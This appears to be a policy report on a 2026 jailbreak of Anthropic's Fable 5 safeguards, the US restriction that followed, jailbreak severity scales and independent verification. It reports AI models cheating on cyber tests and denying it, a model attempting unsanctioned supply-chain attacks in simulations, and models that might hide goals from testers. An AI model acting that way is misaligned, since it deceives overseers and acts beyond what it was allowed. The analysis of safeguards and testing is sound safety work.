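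The letter's signatories accepted that Anthropic's newest models are very good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but denied that the models are "uniquely good" at it. They said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Kimi could do similar work, and that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They also asked the government to commit to an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks.

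Most of the people who signed the letter had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues "haven't yet read the paper" and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore poor evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence about what models on the market could already do, because many of its signatories work with such tools.

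Stamos had seen more of the evidence than most people, but accounts differ on how much. TechSpot says that he reviewed the underlying research and found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities". Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* says that he reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks that weren't also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. If the second account is right, his verdict depends partly on the judgment of whoever wrote the analysis. He also told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis, but most of the people whose opinion he was reporting had not seen the evidence.

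Moussouris is the best outside witness. She read the report and serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report.

Her evidence also has limits. Anthropic chose her, and she has argued for years that export controls on security tools hurt defenders, and helped renegotiate an earlier set of those controls. She describes reading the researchers' work, not replicating it. She probably read the report behind the order, since Anthropic later reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. However, The Atlantic called the document the White House's report, while she calls it third-party research, and Anthropic said on June 12 only that it believed it had the right report. Officials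 could also have had material that neither she nor Anthropic had seen at the time.

Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, takes a position between Moussouris's and the government's. He points out that attackers as well as defenders could use the bypass to spot flaws in code. But he concludes from her description that it did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help.

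Poireault quotes William Wright, who runs the company Closed Door Security and did not sign the letter, as saying that the government's reaction "suggests that the worries around jailbreaking these models are real". Many people probably reasoned the same way. That reasoning can't help decide whether officials were right to shut this product down, although it is reasonable to suppose that they don't shut down a popular product without a reason.

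### From bypass to danger

The government's case starts from Anthropic's April warning, recounted in Fortune (2026), that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely, and it does not depend on Amazon's outputs being dangerous in themselves. On June 30, after the dispute had ended, Anthropic still wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards prevent the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself would not release.

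Within two days of the launch, someone bypassed Anthropic's safeguards with a method that Moussouris considers simple. An official could reasonably worry that anyone who repeated it would soon reach the rest of what the safeguards blocked. The harm might then spread to many victims before anyone noticed, while a pause would reduce Anthropic's sales somewhat and cause its customers some inconvenience. According to NewKerala (2026), Sacks said that Amazon, despite its stake in Anthropic, agreed with the government that the jailbreak was serious.

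The argument is weakest where it generalizes from one bypass to others. Getting a request through the safety margin shows a gap at the outer edge of the safeguards, but the requests of most concern, such as building a chain of exploits, are much further from what the classifiers allow. A technique that relies on a request looking innocent may fail when the request no longer looks innocent.

How much an official should learn from a bypass also depends on how likely one was anyway. Anthropic says every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If that is true both of models whose most important protections hold and of models whose protections will fail completely, finding a narrow jailbreak hardly helps an official tell which kind of model Fable 5 is.

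How quickly and easily this technique worked is more worrying. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch, so they either missed it or saw it and thought it unimportant. Anthropic has not said publicly which. If the testers missed it, officials had some reason to doubt the rest of the testing.

Someone could have tested the danger directly by using the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, but no published account mentions such a test. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which UK AISI tests hacking ability. Officials would have been right about the danger if Fable 5 had matched that performance with the bypass, and Anthropic would have been right if it had done no better than Opus 4.8.

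Lawrence, describing the officials' concerns for Fox Business, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If true, that would be evidence of capability gain, which would make the test unnecessary and justify much of the alarm. But the other accounts don't support it. Axios's sources said that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos and that at least five other companies had called officials, which doesn't mean those companies had broken the safeguards. Moussouris describes nothing like full access. Nobody has named the five companies or published anything they found.

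Evidence of misuse would also have helped the government's case. According to Nolan's account of Semafor's report, officials suspected that the China-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, though it was unclear how they came to suspect this. Such use would show that a hostile group had obtained the technique, but the group could have gained only what the technique made possible.

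Officials also had very little time. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, the commentator mtslive gives them some benefit of the doubt because they were acting on an urgent warning from a trusted company. But mtslive also thinks it very plausible that a proper assessment would find Fable 5 less risky than many open models. Giving officials the benefit of the doubt seems fair for the first day, since a short pause is defensible when they still need to find out whether a bypass is minor or serious.

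But the most informative check took only hours. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do what the report described. Government testers could have run the same comparison over the weekend, and may have done so. Haste became a weaker excuse with each of the eighteen days that officials kept Fable 5 offline.

Amazon's finding also explains only the restriction on Fable 5, but the order covered Mythos 5 as well. Mythos 5 had lighter protections from the start, so a weakness in Fable 5's revealed almost nothing new about it. Lutnick's stated worry, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, could justify restricting both. But that worry is about access, and a laboratory test of a jailbreak can't show whether foreign military intelligence is likely to get it.

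On the public evidence, Amazon's finding supported an urgent investigation and perhaps a brief pause, but not an open-ended worldwide license requirement for two models. Classified evidence could change that judgment, particularly if it showed someone using the bypass to do something only Mythos could do.

### What remains unpublished

Several documents could settle points that are still in dispute:

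- Amazon's report would show how hard the planted flaws were, how much of the exploit the model wrote itself, and how Mythos and Opus did on the same tasks.
- The government's tests, with their dates, would show whether officials had measured any capability gain before the letter went out.
- The NSA's assessment would show what the "proof" was proof of.
- CAISI's results would show whether its researchers really praised the old safeguards, and why the first repair fell short.
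- The other companies' warnings would show whether anyone besides Amazon had broken the safeguards.
- Anthropic's full results would give success rates for each model in its comparison, and a false-alarm rate for the new classifier.

The government could reasonably keep parts of this material secret because they might help attackers, but publishing success rates and test dates would carry little of that risk.

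In their June 18 letter, the four House members also requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the agencies and outside evaluators involved, and the results of any tests of other models against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They offered to hear classified material behind closed doors. On August 3, more than a month after the controls ended, five senators were still asking how officials would distinguish between "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

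## How can the severity of a jailbreak be measured?

The senators wanted to know how officials would tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic had already published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in early July, just after Fable 5 came back, and had worked on it with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would need a different scale.

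### How the scale works

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor scores | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The attacker could already do this | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
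| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain matters most and is scored from 0 to 4. The assessor compares what the jailbroken model produces with what attackers can already use, including vulnerability scanners, public exploit tools and other AI models. The score also depends on reliability. If a model lists fifty possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the two, so the score is lower.

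Gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. Gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, and ease depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting and then yields expert-level exploits would score high on gain and low on ease.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A simple SQL injection (an attack that slips commands to a database through an input such as a web form) is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

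If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This rule is necessary because the scale adds points, so a zero doesn't lower the total. Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic "in spirit", and on a logarithmic scale adding points multiplies the risk. If each point tripled the risk, for example, three extra points would multiply it by 27, but a zero would multiply it by one, leaving it unchanged. Without the rule, a famous and easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could get a fairly high total.

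The assessor may also raise the provisional level but may never lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it, but allows others: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer cannot fix the weakness quickly, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

### The same behavior, two scores

Anthropic's most useful worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same result today would give no gain, because the attacker could find the flaw with any scanner.

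The 2021 case also shows why assessors need the power to raise a level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which would lower the total for a jailbreak that helped find only Log4Shell. But one such flaw can expose an enormous number of systems. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that could justify a higher level.

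CJS-0 means that the jailbreak didn't make the attack any easier. The output can still be harmful, because an attacker can still use Log4Shell against a server that nobody has patched.

### Why some bypasses are harmless

Anthropic trains Fable 5's safety classifiers to separate four categories of cyber use:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
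| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, analyzing malware, responding to an attack | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

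The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, but security professionals carry out high-risk activities every day with the permission of the system's owner. A classifier can't check whether someone has that permission.

Anthropic divides vulnerability finding between two categories according to what other models can do. This principle is sensible but must be hard to apply, because when a user submits code, a classifier can hardly distinguish a flaw that any model would spot from one that only Fable 5 would. This is one reason to have a safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably innocent but that Anthropic blocks anyway. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin gives the user something that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

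A wider safety margin creates more harmless bypasses for people to find, so the number of reported jailbreaks is a poor guide to danger. A cautious developer could receive more reports than a careless one whose model answers the same requests without a jailbreak.

The margin also makes Fable 5 harder for outsiders to measure. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent, so the testers were measuring Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

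The definition of "jailbreak" is disputed. When an AI researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. By that definition, most CJS-0 findings aren't jailbreaks, although Anthropic's scale has a level for them. A company that says it knows of no jailbreaks may be using this strict definition.

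### Scoring Amazon's finding twice

The scale is most useful for finding where two sides disagree. The table below scores the Amazon finding twice, first on Anthropic's account of the facts and then on the government's strongest case, that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's abilities. The scores are estimates, not official ratings.

| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On the government's facts |
|---|---|---|
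| Capability gain | 0: weaker public models could do the same | 4, or close to it: users could reach Mythos-level hacking |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task | High: the technique would work on other offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Low or middling: testers needed several manual steps | High: a simple request got past the safeguards |
| Discoverability | Low: Amazon reported it privately | High: researchers found it within two days of launch |
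| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-4, or close to it |

The two sides could disagree on every row, but whether the finding is rated CJS-0 depends only on the first, the gain. If Anthropic conceded the last three rows, the rating would still be CJS-0 because the gain would still be zero. Conceding only the first row would raise the finding above CJS-0, even if all the other scores were low.

Any dispute over how easily others could discover the bypass would soon have ended, because by June 16 Willison (2026) was quoting Katie Moussouris's description of the technique on his blog, where anyone could read how it worked. Publication would have made a dangerous bypass more dangerous, but if Anthropic's account is correct, it added no danger in this case.

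The possible gain to an attacker was large. According to Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers send those tasks to that model. An attacker who defeated the classifiers completely would gain roughly the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The government's column rests on the assumption that Amazon's technique could deliver most of that difference, but no published test shows that it could.

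Anthropic's column has a weak point too, because the company never published how often the other models succeeded. If those models found the flaws much less reliably than Fable 5, the bypass would save an attacker some time, and an assessor might give it a 1. The other three axes would then count in full, and a simple, public technique could be rated well above CJS-0. The line between 0 and 1 is probably the most important on the scale, and assessors will often have to use judgment to draw it.

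Measuring severity by capability gain can also give a serious lapse in the safeguards the lowest possible rating. The classifiers should have stopped Fable 5 from writing an exploit for Amazon's researchers, but much weaker models could write the same exploit, so the capability gain was zero. The low rating is reasonable if an official wants to know how much damage this bypass could do, but less so if they want to know whether the safeguards will hold next time.

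### Why a block rate is not a risk estimate

Anthropic's best-known figure from the dispute is that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of attempts. That rate alone doesn't measure safety, because an attacker can try more than once.

Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one success is:

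1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a jailbreak has a 1 percent chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once is about 10 percent in 10 attempts, 63 percent in 100, and 95 percent in 300. A script can make 300 attempts quickly.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the provider or the attacker. If the classifier always treats the same words the same way, repeating a blocked prompt achieves nothing. The provider may also notice hundreds of blocked requests and close the account. But attackers learn from their failures. A 99 percent block rate could mean that the classifier lets through a random 1 percent of attempts, or that one wording in every hundred always works. The second is worse, because an attacker who finds such a wording can get through every time afterwards and pass it on to others.

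The block rate also leaves out what the attacker gets. A rough estimate of the added harm would multiply three numbers:

attempts × share that get through × added harm per success

Anthropic's figure is a block rate, so it doesn't measure how much harm a successful attempt adds. If a success adds no harm, as Anthropic maintains for Amazon's technique, the block rate hardly matters. But if a success would give the attacker Mythos-level help, even a 99.9 percent block rate might not be enough, since a million attempts would still produce about a thousand successes.

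It also matters who measured the rate. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99 percent figure. Anthropic claimed only that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed they were very strong.

Developers also often report that testers found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, describes a system that screens all traffic with a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. According to the post, the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested, and no one had yet discovered a universal jailbreak.

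If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce at least one success in 300 attempts about 95 percent of the time. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 failed attempts, the limit is about 0.1 percent, which still allows up to about 100 successes in 100,000 attempts.

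The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what attackers will do, which is much harder to justify. Three thousand attempts with one family of tricks put a limit on how often that family works, but not on how often an untried trick works. Hours of testing are even harder to interpret, because a tester can spend a hundred hours on a hundred different ideas or on one.

Some attack will presumably always work. Resilient Cyber recounts a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how hard a jailbreak is to find or how useful it would be to an attacker.

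One measure of severity is the estimated cost of jailbreaking a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests models for many developers before release, estimated this cost for several models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI's attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. A price is more useful to officials than a block rate because they can compare it with what a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could afford. But the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cover only the attacks that FAR.AI tried. Severity also depends on what the model can do, so a cheap jailbreak of a model with modest abilities may matter less than an expensive jailbreak of Mythos 5.

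### What software security learned from its own scale

Anthropic pointed to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as the kind of agreed standard that AI lacks. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the specification from FIRST, which maintains CVSS, defines Base metrics for the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users. Threat metrics cover qualities that change over time, and Environmental metrics cover those specific to one user's systems.

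A CVSS Base score rates a flaw itself, while Anthropic's CJS scale rates what a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing options. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* gives the Log4Shell flaw a Base score of 10.0, the maximum, and that score doesn't fall as more scanners can detect the flaw. A jailbreak that only helps an attacker find Log4Shell can still score zero on the CJS scale if existing scanners already find it.

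CVSS gave security teams a common language, but many came to use its Base score to decide which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing fixes by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. This is because the Base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, which designs the system, calls the Base score a worst-case figure and strongly recommends adding the Threat and Environmental metrics. So part of the problem is how people use CVSS, and they could misuse a jailbreak scale in the same way.

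CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to set federal agencies' deadlines for fixing security flaws largely by CVSS score. Resilient Cyber reports that a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, replaced this approach with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

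Anthropic's scale has no counterpart to that estimate. None of its four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak or where the model is running, although an assessor could presumably raise the level if the jailbreak is being used. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one technique used on two systems, a customer service chatbot and a model that can operate a company's live infrastructure by itself. The technique could get the same CJS score on both, but jailbreaking the second could do far more damage.

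### Disputes over the scale

Resilient Cyber's main complaint is about ownership. If the companies whose models are under assessment also maintain the scale, it will have the same credibility problem as software vendors who score their own flaws. Experience so far gives some reason for concern. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that developers do listen to FAR.AI's reports, but that they contest severity and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. (Gleave leads FAR.AI.)

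The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from arguing for a lower rating once the scores are totaled. But a developer who wants a low rating can still dispute the individual axis scores, most obviously the one for capability gain. Who does the scoring therefore matters at least as much as the rules.

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wrote in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the choice was still an open question. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. On Anthropic's scale, every new public model can therefore reduce the severity of the next jailbreak. Developers also raise the baseline themselves. Anthropic itself made Opus 4.8, one of the models that made Amazon's finding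 look ordinary. If several companies each release a slightly more capable model, each jailbreak may look minor beside the previous release, even though attackers end up with much better tools than they had a year earlier.

A moving baseline, which compares a model with the other tools available at the time, is the right choice for deciding whether to restrict one particular model. Taking Fable 5 away from an attacker who can do the same work with Kimi K2.7 achieves very little. But a moving baseline doesn't show how dangerous AI models have become overall, so an official who cares about that trend would also need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a stated date.

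The draft also doesn't say how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act, so two officials could agree that a finding is CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to take the model offline. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but that commitment applies only to Anthropic.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, which scores a technique from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. The score doesn't account for what attackers could already do, so a technique that yields dangerous but widely available information could score much higher there than on Anthropic's scale. OWASP, a software security organization, is developing a broader system for scoring AI vulnerabilities, which had reached version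 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. The project's founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a founding member, considers it the most natural place for a jailbreak scale.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes. The proposal brings the industry nearer to a common scale, but developers would still control that scale.

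## Who should check a safety finding?

A severity score depends a good deal on who assigns it. Five kinds of organisation could check a finding like Amazon's, and they differ in how much of the model they can see, what they know, and what they stand to gain or lose.

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Interests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including weights, usage records and old versions | Knows its own model best | Loses sales if the finding is serious | Largely its own choice |
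| A rival or business partner | A customer's access, plus anything the developer shares | Often strong | Mixed, and hard for outsiders to weigh | No duty |
| A government institute, such as CAISI or UK AISI | Early access under voluntary agreements, often with safeguards off | Strong, but few people | Answers to politicians | No fixed duty; practice varies |
| An intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Early access under a voluntary federal framework | Strong on hacking | May want to use the model itself | Keeps most of its work secret |
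| An accredited outside auditor | Whatever a contract or a law provides | Varies; the profession is new | Independent, unless the developer pays | A public summary, under current proposals |

The developer can usually check a finding fastest. Anthropic responded to Amazon's report on the day of the order, but left the exploit code out of its response. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries.

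### Amazon's mixed interests

Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. It also sold Claude to its own cloud customers, so it lost cloud business in the shutdown too. But Amazon also builds models that compete with Claude. The Miami Herald listed Amazon among the companies that Anthropic let use Mythos for defensive security work, which probably explains how Amazon's researchers could test Mythos alongside Fable 5.

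*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the June order as the result of a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, with no independent validation and no public written record. This is right about the procedure, but the competitor, Amazon, is also an investor with $13 billion in Anthropic. It probably loses more from a worldwide shutdown than it gains from a few weeks of weaker competition, so its financial interests mostly favored keeping quiet. Amazon may have had other motives, such as fear of blame if attackers used Fable 5 through its cloud, or a wish for goodwill in Washington, but there is no public evidence for either.

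A tester with a conflict of interest can still report a true result, so officials didn't need to determine the tester's motive. The easiest way to check the result is to have someone without a stake in it run the same prompts.

### CAISI's capacity and independence

CAISI was the obvious body to check the finding. According to Rasser, it has agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It is hard to judge how thorough they were, because NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists published assessments of only a few models.

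CAISI is also small. Rasser estimates that it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

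Its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out after four days as director, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

CAISI played little part in the first decision about Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* repeats Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

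In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. If that is right, and they accepted, Cairncross was helping to run the government's testing body in June while he was pressing Anthropic to withdraw its model. CAISI's researchers may still have worked honestly, but outsiders had no way to check. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being near the president could bring the center money and attention.

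NIST gives CAISI the job of evaluating dangerous capabilities and of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The second job conflicts with the first because it gives CAISI some reason to go easy on American models in public.

CAISI has published almost nothing about its evaluations lately. Gizmodo, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, named Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing them. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, complained in August that the reported halt would also cut off information about Chinese models, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. As late as November, the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research.

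In practice, the halt seems to have covered only American models. NIST's list includes assessments of three Chinese models since June (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), along with technical guidance, but no assessment of an American model in that period.

### Testing by the security agencies

The June 2 executive order divided model testing among the NSA, CISA and others, and did not give CAISI the central role. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to officials who wanted national security questions about AI to stay with the traditional security agencies. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

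The NSA knows more about real hacking operations than any civilian tester, and it can compare a model with attack tools unknown to the public. That is a serious argument for involving it, because how much a model adds to attackers' capabilities depends on what they already have. But the agency is also a customer. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the NSA uses Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. Wanting few others to have the model, or wanting the developer's goodwill, could bias the agency's advice.

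The order also leaves the NSA to check its own work. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. In October, the two bodies and CISA jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions.

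### A published finding from a body that cannot restrict

Britain's AISI, by contrast, publishes results but has no power to order a restriction. On December 1, 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an imitation company network whose security design had been reviewed. The network had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find a route by themselves.

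| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs; an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model | Failed every run |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

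If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs let testers be about 95 percent confident that the model's true success rate against that network is above 78 percent. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about once in twenty tries (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But repeating the attack on one network can't show how the model would do against a network with a different design.

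The test conditions also favored the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the models do in public deployment.

Even with these limits, the published result answers questions that the government left open in June. Readers know which models the institute tested, on what, with which safeguards, and how an earlier model did on the same task. They also know about the setup error, so they can discount the result for it. The British response was aimed at defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

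A tester that can't restrict a model may find it easier to get access, since the developer risks less by granting it. It may also find it easier to be frank. In September, UK AISI published an unflattering result from a test it had run before GPT-6 Astra's release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

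The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer can withdraw access. That same month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get the two companies' next models. The reason emerged in October. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the British, then changed its mind.

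### What independent replication needs

Replication means that a second team runs the test and gets the same answer. For a jailbreak, the second team needs at least five things:

- The same model version. Anthropic replaced the classifier before Fable 5 came back, so anyone who tries Amazon's technique on the public product now is testing a different system. During the shutdown the public couldn't test it at all. Somebody has to keep the old version available to checkers.
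- The same safeguard settings. With safeguards off, a test measures what the model can do, as Zero Energy did. With safeguards on, it measures what a user can get, as Amazon's test did. A claim that the public can reach a dangerous ability needs both.
- The exact prompts, which the checker keeps in confidence. A small change of wording can decide whether a classifier blocks a request.
- Baseline models with the same tools, the same guidance and the same number of attempts. Otherwise a difference in score may only reflect a difference in effort.
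- A definition of success, agreed before the test. Amazon's exploit demonstration shows why. If the model writes most of an exploit and a person finishes it by hand, one team could record a success and another a failure.

Governments are still working out these methods. In the US, NIST published its draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on November 24, and it is open for comment until February 22, 2027. An international network of ten government testing bodies, including the American and British ones, finished its first shared guidance in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

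Joint testing already works when it is politically easy. The same month, the American and British institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares the Chinese model with others on building complete exploits from known vulnerabilities and gives error bars for the success rates. Nothing technical seems to prevent the two institutes from doing the same for a disputed American model. Open-weight models are even easier to test jointly, because any laboratory can download and keep the same version.

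### What behavioral tests cannot verify

Even a perfectly replicated test shows only what a model did during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute's researchers gave five frontier models cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats can score well without having the ability being tested, so the checker has to examine how it got its answer.

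In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally that no amount of testing can distinguish a model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it is tested from a model with no such objective, because both produce the same test record. They call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

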